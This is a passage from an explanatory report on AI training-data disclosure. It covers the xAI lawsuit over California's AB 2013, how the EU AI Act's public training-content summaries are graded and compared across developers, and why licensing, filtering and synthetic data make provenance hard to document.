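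The free-speech argument came closest to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak or silence them. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law that closely fits it. Judge Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied a milder test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

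xAI also called the law too vague, since it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He considered the record too thin to settle the question.

Loring (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the ruling, emphasizes that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime.

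The two sides disagree mostly about how much detail the law requires. California says that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, adds that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. That is a fair point about any one book or web page, but a selection can be valuable even when other people own every item in it.

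xAI's own summary weakens its case, because it shows that a developer can publish something without giving away secrets. Its better argument is that the law doesn't tell it how much more to publish. A fixed form would largely answer this, as the bank form did for banks. California could have avoided part of the lawsuit by writing one.

xAI argued that no consumer could usefully judge an AI model from information about its datasets, which Judge Bernal found hard to believe. Nobody has tested the claim on readers. The mall survey of bank notices suggests that the result would depend heavily on the summaries' layout, which California leaves to the developer.

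The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed in support of the looser test. The institute argues that courts should be lenient toward laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, as long as the laws don't unduly burden the company's speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety information.

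### Proposals for naming individual works

The EU and California have the best-known training-data disclosure laws, and some legislators want to go further. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted material. California's AB 412, which legislators were considering for a second year in June 2026, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Joe Mullin objects in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that this information often doesn't exist. A developer can usually record which website a page came from, but few web pages reliably record who owns each paragraph and photograph.

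## What AI developers have published so far

By December 2025 the EU's disclosure duty had applied to new models for four months. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5, Google released Gemini 3 and the French company Mistral released its 3-series. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future pointed out in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that none of the three had published a summary on the official template. All three had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which repeats the duty.

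AI developers have described their training data in short passages in their technical documents. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-5 on "diverse datasets, including information that is publicly available on the internet", along with material from partners, users and paid trainers. Google's passage is the most informative because it lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, user data, synthetic data and data from its own business operations.

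Developers wrote these passages without a standard form to fill in, and California's law does not provide one. Google's passage covers about three of the law's twelve items: the kinds of source, whether any data was licensed, and whether any was synthetic. It doesn't mention the number of data points, their copyright status or the dates of collection.

### From five documents to eighty

The fullest record of the EU summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's first search, which ended in January 2026. ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI.) The researchers used search engines and AI chatbots, then looked by hand through developers' legal pages, technical reports and model download sites. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta,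 Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

They did find four labelled summaries from smaller organizations: Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, for SmolLM3-3B; the Swiss AI Initiative for Apertus; the Polish project SpeakLeash for Bielik; and the image company Bria AI for Bria 3.2. A fifth document, Microsoft's "data summary card" for its Phi-4 model, followed the template's outline but did not claim to be an EU summary. In the section on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

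By 24 March, the ADAPT Centre still counted only four developers with summaries (*New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, 2026). On 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

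The dates on the summaries suggest that developers were responding more to enforcement than to the duty to publish them. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the EU in November 2025 and dated the first version of its summary 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the law required it. OpenAI dated its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 on 29 and 30 July, just before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. It had the summary for GPT-6 Astra ready the day before the model came out on 3 September. This fits Warso and Keller's suspicion that developers were buying time until enforcement.

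The two totals can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, and some of these cover models from 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. The list of missing summaries is uncertain too. Google has 14 of the 46 entries, more than any other developer, but its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family names one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as covered. The list also has no Chinese models. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and named Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu among those without one. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published summaries, but Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu appear on neither the list of published summaries nor the list of missing ones.

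### How the graders score a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 small questions in eight parts. Seven follow the template's headings, such as public datasets, crawled data and user data. The eighth covers the document as a whole, including whether people can find it and whether it has a version number. A grader scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable.

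The researchers weighted each item from 1 to 25 points by judging how much the information matters. Under AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the date of the last update is worth 1 point. The list of crawled domain names is worth up to 100, with 25 each for providing the list, getting it right, making it easy to open and making it readable. A summary's score is the share of available points it earns. If a part had one item worth 25 points and another worth 1, a developer that supplied only the lighter item would get 1 point out of 26, or about 4 percent.

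Each item counts toward one of two scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can access and understand it. Each score then becomes a letter grade: A+ from 95 percent, A from 90, B+ from 80, B from 75, C+ from 60, C from 50, D+ from 40, D from 25, and F below that. A C is a poor grade on this scale, since the lab defines it as documentation that is "not transparent and useful" and has major limitations.

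By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries. The table gives percentages for ten developers, taken from the lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | 94–97 | 97 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 86–90 | 96–97 |
| Bria AI | 2 | 85–86 | 95–96 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 81 | 85 |
| Mistral | 5 | 54–58 | 58 |
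| xAI | 2 | 57–71 | 51–55 |
| Google | 2 | 60–61 | 53 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 57–60 | 48–49 |
| Meta | 3 | 53 | 48–49 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 64–69 | 42–47 |

Ten of the 64 summaries earned grades in the A or B range on both scores. They came from six developers, all small compared with the companies in the lower half of the table. The six companies the researchers first checked in January now had 26 graded summaries in total, all of which received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness.

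Some models that anyone can download have poor summaries of their training data. DeepSeek-V4 received two D+ grades, and Microsoft's Phi-4 card, with a D and an F, is the lowest-graded document on the list. Apertus scores well because its developers publish the data as well as the model.

### How far to trust the grades

The researchers openly favor more disclosure. Mozilla funded the study, and one of its three authors leads the Mozilla Foundation's AI policy work. But their method is public down to the individual item, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can see which items lost points.

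One researcher scored each summary, and a second went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, as one would expect from that arrangement, so nobody knows how much two people working separately would differ. Scores for the five documents from January had changed by no more than about three points by December. Small changes can still alter a letter grade, and Bria 3.2 went from A to A+ for usefulness when its score rose from 94.74 to 95.

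A summary also gets full marks for a "No" answer. If a developer answers that it used no crawlers, the graders remove the follow-up questions from the total. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, and the template has almost no questions about licensed data, so the company received 100 percent for transparency on public, crawled, user and synthetic data. The grade fairly measures how well Bria AI filled in the form, but a reader still learns very little about which pictures the company used.

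*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. But a small team that used only public datasets can paste in a list of links, while a company with its own crawler, publishing deals and millions of users has many more questions to answer and more people who might sue over the answers. The argument works better for individual fields of the summary, since any company that runs a crawler can count how much it took from each site, whatever its size.

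The graders counted optional fields as required, to reward developers who volunteer more. On the published list of items, the optional comments about crawling are worth 100 points, as much as the compulsory list of domain names, so a developer that did only what the template requires could lose marks. In practice the graders seem more lenient. Anthropic left out the crawling comments for Claude Opus 5 and still got 100 percent for clarity on crawled data, although three of the five items for that field count toward clarity.

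The scores have two further limits that matter more for readers. The graders assume that an answer is true unless the document contradicts itself, so a false "No" would score as well as an honest one. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test the scores with the summaries' intended users, so a usefulness grade records two researchers' opinion of whether a rightsholder could use the document. People in the mall survey of bank notices rated four very different notices as equally clear, which is a reason not to treat opinions about clarity as evidence of understanding.

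### Three summaries side by side

The difference between the high and low grades is visible in the documents, though not in every field. The table compares the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5 and received B+ and A+, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which received C+ and D+, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5 and received C and D+.

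| Field | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Top band, with a figure of 17 trillion tokens | Top band | Top band |
| Large public datasets | 18 named, with links and license terms | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on two platforms |
| Commercial licenses | No | "Other (see below)" | Yes |
| Users' conversations with the model | No | No | Yes |
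| Data from other services | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Apparently no answer | Kinds of website | Kinds of website, and ".com, .org, and .net" |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | Apparently no answer | Three named GPT models, and unnamed others | Types of model |
| Other sources | No | Data made by staff and contractors | Printed texts the company acquired |

The Swiss developers disclose the most about public datasets. They describe the contents of each of the 18 in a sentence or two, and for some they also explain how they filtered the data. One of the 18, FineWeb-2, is a cleaned selection of Common Crawl pages in many languages that anyone can download and search. The developers also report removing pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025, including pages copied years earlier.

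One developer that publishes nearly all its data ticked "Yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data but apparently left out the details that should follow. The lab that graded the form still gave the developer 80 percent for transparency and 100 for usefulness on crawling. Anthropic, which named its crawler, described its behavior and answered the domain question vaguely, got 65 and 24. In this case, the lab penalized missing details less than a poor answer.

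OpenAI changed the EU form in one place. It added a third box to the yes-or-no question about commercial licensing agreements and ticked that one, explaining that its partnerships are broad and may include the right to show partners' content in its products, or access to material such as archives. That may well be accurate, since a deal with a newspaper can cover several things. But a program collecting the EU answers would find neither yes nor no ticked, and a bank that altered the table in its privacy notice this way would lose its safe harbor.

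Fixed questions can also make odd answers easier to spot. OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and it names only its own crawler, GPTBot. But the company was founded in December 2015, so the answer must include pages that someone else collected, which belong elsewhere on the form.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe training on people's chats, but they tick different boxes. Anthropic answers "Yes" to the question about conversations with the model. OpenAI answers "No" to that question and "Yes" to the next one, about its other services, where it lists products such as ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Presumably OpenAI reads the first question as asking only about GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. Someone comparing only the first box would wrongly conclude that Anthropic trains on conversations and OpenAI doesn't.

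### Websites without names

The template requires large developers to list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled. In August the lab reported that no developer had indicated which specific websites it crawled. OpenAI says the most relevant domains for GPT-6 Astra include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". NVIDIA left the field empty in its summary for the Nemotron models.

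Anthropic mentions .com, .org and .net, but the template asks for full domain names, which a site owner would recognize. Hundreds of millions of websites share these three endings.

Part of the explanation may be that the rule was hard to follow. Two weeks after the template came out, Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (2025) that developers did not know how to measure the size of the content, or whether to rank domains separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or all together. He noted that vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less. Such confusion could explain why a list was drawn up by an odd method, but it is a poor reason for having no list a year later.

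Without the missing names, outsiders also can't test Warso and Keller's main conjecture. They argued that the big developers all train on essentially the same public material, and that properly completed summaries would show nearly identical lists of domains. On this view, a list reveals no trade secret, and companies avoid publishing it because it would show how much of the public web they have all taken. If the lists turned out to differ a lot, the companies' case for secrecy would be stronger.

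The lab that reviewed the summaries looked for the sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training data and found none of them. In one such lawsuit, filed in 2025, the social media site Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped users' comments to train its models.

### Common Crawl without a date

The field for public datasets has a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl but don't say which of its snapshots of the web they used. Common Crawl releases new snapshots regularly, and each contains a different set of pages, so a novelist looking for her website would have to search them all.

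Google doesn't name any dataset. In the box for a list of large public datasets, it writes that they include "data across various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It gave the same answer for Gemma 4, a separate model that people can download. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* notes that the two summaries differ very little. Both received 6 percent for transparency on public data and zero for usefulness.

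The European Commission has told rightsholders to expect much more. Its *General FAQ* says they will receive "a list of all large publicly available datasets" and detailed information about scraped data.

Many answers also commit the developer to nothing. Google says it "may use" internal models to generate synthetic data and that its filtering "may involve" removing harmful content. OpenAI says it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". Readers can't tell from these statements whether the developer did any of this. A bank can't answer "may" on its form, and must answer "Yes" if it wants to keep the option of sharing.

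### One document for many models

Google's Gemini summary covers a family of models and lists eight members, including Gemini 3 Pro Image, which makes pictures, and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google states that each later model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to separate documents for details. It gives one data cut-off for the family, January 2025, but notes that it may update models after that.

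The EU rules allow a single summary for several models only if the content would be identical for each. The lab doubts that it would be for Google's family, because the models and their training differ considerably. Anthropic and Mistral publish a summary for each model, and the lab found that these often show real differences within a family.

OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, none for the related models Sol and Terra. If those two are small modifications of Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish separate summaries for them. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing how the models were built, and a summary is supposed to be one source of that information.

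Publishing a separate document for each model doesn't help much if the text stays the same. The lab's graders found OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra equally informative, whatever OpenAI changed in its data between the two models. The summaries have identical scores, to the nearest percent, in all eight parts.

### Finding the documents

In 2013 a program found thousands of bank forms by searching each bank's website for the form's standard title. The EU summaries have a standard title too, but the lab still had to look for them largely by hand. The law requires developers to publish the summary alongside the model, but OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act. The lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summary pages more or less by accident. Microsoft and Hugging Face used the title "Data Summary", which could refer to several other kinds of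 document.

Developers publish their summaries in different places and formats. Kieran Maynard, who has been entering the summaries into a database, describes the search for them in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Google, Meta and OpenAI published PDF files, and Microsoft published a plain text card. Hugging Face built an interactive page for SmolLM3, and Maynard had to extract the answers from its source code to copy them. Maynard points out that there is no official list of summaries, so even finding out who has published one takes research.

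### What a comparison can show

Maynard's database is the closest counterpart to the 2013 and 2016 bank studies, but it is much smaller. One version had 11 entries. Every developer in the first comparison ticked "Yes" for public datasets, so that question didn't help readers tell them apart. But Google, Meta and OpenAI reported training on images, sound and video, while the small open developers reported only text. OpenAI and Meta answered "Yes" to the question about user data, and Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered "No".

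In the 11-entry version, Maynard found six models in the top size band for training text, more than 10 trillion tokens, five in the middle band and none in the lowest. SmolLM3-3B shares the top band with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The "3B" stands for 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and a model of that size can run on a laptop. A business choosing between this small, free model and one of those powerful commercial systems will therefore find the same size box ticked for both.

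The answers are probably true, since developers of small models can compensate for size by training on more text, and everyone has access to the same text on the web. But the top band has no upper limit, so Apertus 1.5, trained on 17 trillion tokens, falls in the same band as a model trained on ten times as much. Readers know the figure only because the Swiss developers chose to write it beside the tick. Within a year of the template's publication, the band was too broad to tell models apart, while the seven rows of the bank form still distinguish one bank from another after 17 years.

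Maynard thought that the early absences had more to do with the later deadline for older models than with openness. That deadline explains the absences for older models, but not for GPT-5 or Gemini 3, which came out after the duty began, or for the six Anthropic models that the lab listed as missing summaries and judged to be already covered by the duty.

Readers can therefore compare the present summaries only by their checkboxes, which show which media a developer used, whether it licensed or crawled anything, and whether it trained on its customers' data. For customer data, they also have to read the written explanation. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer took her work, or a business that wants to know which material shaped a model most, has to rely on prose that each company wrote in its own words under a fixed heading, as banks did in their 2001 privacy notices.

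## Why training data is harder to describe than bank data

A bank that fills in its privacy form describes what it does with records it holds about its own customers. An AI developer has to describe material that strangers wrote for other purposes. Often someone else collected, copied, filtered and mixed that material before the developer downloaded it. Some of the vagueness in the published summaries may therefore be there because developers don't know the details, not because they are hiding them.

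### One forum comment

Suppose in 2019 a gardener called Ana posts a 120-word comment on a small forum, explaining how she saved her tomatoes from blight. A public web crawl copies the page. A university group filters out most of the crawl but keeps Ana's comment. Somebody else adds the group's dataset to a larger package and uploads it with a label saying anyone may use it. Heron AI, the fictional developer from the earlier example, trains a model on the package. When a user asks about tomato blight, the model gives Ana's advice in different words. A second fictional company, Plover AI, then collects a million of the model's answers and trains its own model on them.

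| Step | What the developer can know | What a form could show |
|---|---|---|
| Ana posts the comment | Her username and the date, if the page shows them | The forum's domain name, at most |
| A public crawl copies the page | The page's address and the date of the copy | The name and date of the crawl |
| A university group filters the crawl | The filtering rules, if the group published them | The dataset's name and version, and a link to the rules |
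| A third party repackages the dataset | The package's name and its license label, which may be wrong | The name, the label, and whether the developer checked it |
| Heron trains a model on the package | Every file that went in, but not what the model learned from each | Datasets, amounts and the largest domains |
| Heron's model paraphrases Ana | The wording of the answer, but not which texts shaped it | Nothing about Ana |
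| Plover trains a model on the answers | The name and version of Heron's model | The same, with a link to Heron's own summary |

Only the forum has Ana's email address and the terms she agreed to when she joined, and the crawl doesn't pass on either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. That leaves those questions to whoever uses the copy. A bank can match an opt-out to a customer's account, but Heron couldn't match one to Ana because it has never dealt with her and has only a username.

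### Labels that change on the way

A license sets out what other people may do with a work. When a dataset passes between several people or organizations, its license often goes missing or changes, and researchers have measured how often.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), an early study by AI researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for post-training. At the time, more than 70 percent had no stated license on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data. Where Hugging Face did show a license, the experts put 66 percent in a different category, and the site's label was often looser than the dataset's creators had intended.

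Tracing the datasets to their origins cut the share with no known license from about 72 percent to 30 percent. More than half of the missing licenses could therefore be found by looking for them, which suggests that some of what a developer doesn't know about its data is information it hasn't looked up.

The group's second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets. It found that only a quarter of the text datasets had licenses forbidding commercial use, but 99.8 percent of the text, by quantity, had at least one source with such a restriction. Often that source was a commercial AI model whose owner forbids people to use its output to build a competitor. Whether such terms bind a developer who later uses the dataset is an open legal question, which the team did not try to settle.

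Later work suggests that labels have not become much more reliable. Permissive licenses allow almost any reuse as long as the license text and copyright notice stay with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., February 2026) found that 96.5 percent of the permissively licensed datasets it examined did not include the license text, so users who wanted to comply did not receive the text they had to pass on.

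In July the same team (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*) followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application using that model. In 62.3 percent of chains, at least one of the three items had no declared license. When the dataset had none, the model still had a definite license in 88.8 percent of those chains. For example, 1,656 applications use the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 under a permissive license. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three have licenses that require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

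The sample is narrow, since only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and the researchers studied popular ones. A missing license also doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. But the finding matters for disclosure, because people filling in a form that asks for a dataset's license will usually give its license label. Readers will then see a definite answer, even though the evidence for it may have been lost two steps earlier.

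A small share of datasets causes most of the problem, which makes it easier to fix. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model was given a definite license despite its unlicensed source. Settling the license status of a few widely used collections, such as the image set ImageNet-1K, would resolve much of the problem.

### Filtering and mixing

Developers rarely publish their rules for keeping or discarding web pages. One recent exception is K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers, the K2 Team, describe their methods at length in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

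Three programs rated the quality of 7.75 billion web documents. Their scores were converted to a 20-step scale, and each document was sorted by the highest of its three scores. Ana's comment would reach the top tier if just one program rated it highly, without any person having looked at it.

The K2 Team also removed duplicates, keeping the copy from whichever source it ranked higher. It ranked Common Crawl above HPLT, a collection that itself draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. If Ana's comment were in both, it would be counted as Common Crawl's. A developer with the opposite ranking would train on the same 120 words and report a different source, and both reports would be true. The notices of two banks that share the same customer's payment history couldn't differ in this way, because the form covers what they do with the data, whichever system it came from.

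Good records would help with much of this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the minimum to record for each part of a training collection: its sources, how the developer collected it, its license and restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the exact version used in training. Most of this is ordinary bookkeeping, but a developer has to start early. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes software that can trace an individual record in a finished dataset to its source. According to the paper, users can't add this tracing to datasets they already have, and it covers only the step from the raw file to the final dataset. The software could connect Heron's package to the files Heron downloaded, but not to Ana's forum.

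### When a model writes the data

Developers now do something like the last two steps of Ana's story on a very large scale. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and AI models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the family's training text. To keep this text varied, the K2 Team drew on a searchable index of 994 million web documents. The start-up Arcee had an outside firm, DatologyAI, curate all the pre-training data for its Trinity models, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were web text that a model reworded. Unless the firm kept a link from each reworded passage to the original page, Arcee could not tell Ana whether any passage came from her comment.

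*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, distinguishes between how a synthetic item was generated and how it affected a model. Plover can document the first by recording which model produced each answer, when, and in response to what question.

The second history is much harder to recover. A hundred gardeners may have given the same advice about blight, and the text of the answer doesn't show whether Heron's model learned it from Ana. In the *OriginBlame* experiments, researchers tried to make a model forget particular records it had memorized, but they could still extract the content because the model had also learned it from other sources. Even a complete list of inputs would therefore not show Ana how her comment affected the model.

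Developers often don't know exactly where their training data came from. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, the most common origin of synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15 percent. A developer that uses one of those datasets can't disclose the version, even if it wants to.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) measured how far these chains go. They chose four model releases with unusually good public documentation and first tried to trace one model's ancestry by hand. After many hours they still had no reasonably complete picture, so they built a system of AI agents to read the papers, code and dataset descriptions and follow each reference upstream. The system found 1,060 dependencies that a separate AI check confirmed against the cited sources, and some chains were eight links long. The total is a minimum because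 the system could find only documented dependencies.

Two of the cases show how a truthful summary can miss something. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model, states that OpenAI models generated its training data, but the appendix mentions another source, whose code used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3, whose EU summary the Dublin graders rated among the better ones, was trained on a collection of mathematical web pages called FineMath. A program trained on quality ratings from Meta's model Llama 3 chose those pages. Llama wrote none of the text, so its name would not belong in an answer about synthetic data, but its ratings helped determine what SmolLM3 was trained on. Adhikesaven and colleagues talked to some of the original developers and found that in several cases they had not known about the connections.

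AI text also reaches developers without anyone ordering it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate comes from running AI-writing detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and correcting for the detectors' known errors. The share was 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent on the most prominent. The least-linked sites are mostly small business and personal sites with a few dozen pages or fewer, so most of them would be too small for the EU's list of top domains.

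A developer that used this snapshot and generated no synthetic data of its own would still have trained on plenty of AI writing, and could not name the models that produced it. But it could give the snapshot's date, which OpenAI and Anthropic leave out of their EU summaries. Readers could use the date to estimate roughly how much AI writing the raw crawl contained.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

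Forms leave Ana's questions unanswered for three different reasons, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information to disclose. Heron doesn't know whether Ana agreed to anything, and it may have inherited a dataset with no license or no version number. Penalties can make a developer search harder, as the auditors did when they found most of the missing licenses, and keep better records. But even under threat of a penalty, a developer can't recover information nobody recorded, or reliably measure one comment's influence on a model when researchers don't know how.

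Sometimes the developer knows what is in its training data but won't disclose it. Heron has a copy of the files it trained on, so it can count how many words came from each website and look up the date of each crawl. In such cases, the remedy is a regulator that requires an answer or receives the sensitive part in confidence.

Some answers are too long for a box on a form, such as Heron's 10,000 top domains or a list of 1,060 dependencies. In these cases the developer knows the answer and isn't hiding it, so pressing for a better short answer achieves little. The developer can give a short answer and link to the full list or to a searchable copy of the data. The bank form never needed such a link, because a bank can answer each of the seven rows completely with one word.

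### How much is withholding

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assumes that developers know what data they used, and notes that much of this information remains undisclosed. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a research survey, gives commercial reasons for this, including the fear of giving knowledge to rivals. Blankvoort and colleagues add that developers used to disclose more, and became secretive as competition grew and they tried to avoid liability. If so, the difficulty of describing training data can't be the only reason they now disclose less.

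The risk of liability gives developers that hold pirated works a strong reason to describe their training data vaguely. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on the books in the case was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Jewitt and colleagues report that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

Developers that published their training data are the best evidence of how much others could disclose. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, its code, its training logs and intermediate versions of all six models. The largest model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use, so thorough documentation is possible for models much larger than a demonstration. Another example is Apertus, whose Swiss developers named 18 datasets in their EU summary.

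This comparison has limits, because a university has less to lose from disclosure than a company with competitors and lawsuits. For the later stages of training, the K2 Team says that others can regenerate the data with its published pipelines, which discloses less than publishing the exact text would. Even after publishing, the team knows which crawl a page came from but, like Heron, doesn't know whether the page's author would have objected.

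A company can release a model without saying much about its training data. Anyone can download Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in its training-data documentation. The company states that its datasets include public-domain content and content that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", which is true of nearly any collection of text.

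The law allows developers to withhold some information. Open Future had proposed that they disclose exact figures for the size and composition of their datasets, and strong transparency on licensed data. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges and asking for very little about licenses. A developer that ticks "over 10 trillion tokens" has complied, even if it knows the exact number.

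Most of the gaps in the big developers' EU summaries, such as the missing domain names and crawl dates, exist because the developers withheld the information or didn't bother to count it. They need most of this information to build their models, and can work out the rest by counting.

Publishing training data would tell the people who wrote it much less than they want to know. If Heron published its pre-training data, as the K2 Team did, Ana could search for her sentence and find it. She still would not learn who decided that her comment was free to use, if anyone did, or how much of the model's gardening advice came from her.

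### Do lists hide the choices?

Orr argued in October 2026 that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable, because it leaves out the reasons behind the dataset, which determine whose data developers include and whose interests they protect. Documentation written afterwards makes matters worse by turning a series of improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see that the decisions could have been different.

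Drawing on interviews with dataset creators, Orr (2024) reports that datasets reflect the "personal judgments and trade-offs of their creators", who work under technical and organizational limits. In FineMath, for example, Llama's ratings shaped the selection of pages, but a list of those pages would not show this.

The K2 Team's report contains the kind of reasoning that Orr finds missing. The team compared three mixtures of web text, mathematics and other material. One did best in trials with small models but worst in projections for a model about twenty times larger, so the team switched to a mixture with more web text. It predicted a difference of about two points in average test scores between the best and worst mixtures. The report also explains that the team kept wrong answers in its synthetic mathematics because a solution that ends in an error may still contain thousands of useful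 tokens, and discarding it would reduce variety.

Ana's comment might be in such a model partly because web text was expected to raise the test scores of large models. A researcher can use that explanation, for instance to argue that the tests ignore what gardeners or speakers of smaller languages need. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Kasia Odrozek describes every dataset as a system of governance and argues that open datasets make their governance decisions visible and open to challenge. The K2 report supports that claim, although Odrozek also notes that sharing large pre-training datasets has become rare.

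The explanation is nearly useless to Ana, who wants to know whether her comment is in the data. A list or a searchable copy would tell her. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive license that its compilers had no right to grant. In 2023 a Danish rightsholders' group forced its withdrawal. To do so, the group needed to know which books were in the dataset, but not why anyone had chosen them. *Bartz v. Anthropic* depended partly on a third kind of information, how the company had obtained its copies. Orr is right that contents alone don't explain a dataset, but goes too far in calling them insufficient for meaningful accountability, because rightsholders have already used them to get results.

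Asking developers for reasons also gives up the bank form's main advantage, which is easy comparison. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), an early proposal for documenting training data, words its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Creators are meant to read the questions before collecting any data, and to change their plans if the answers would be embarrassing. That is close to the self-inspection that Swire credited to the banks' long notices, and it may well improve datasets. But readers can't easily compare two developers' explanations of why they chose their data, and a developer can simply answer "we selected diverse, high-quality sources".

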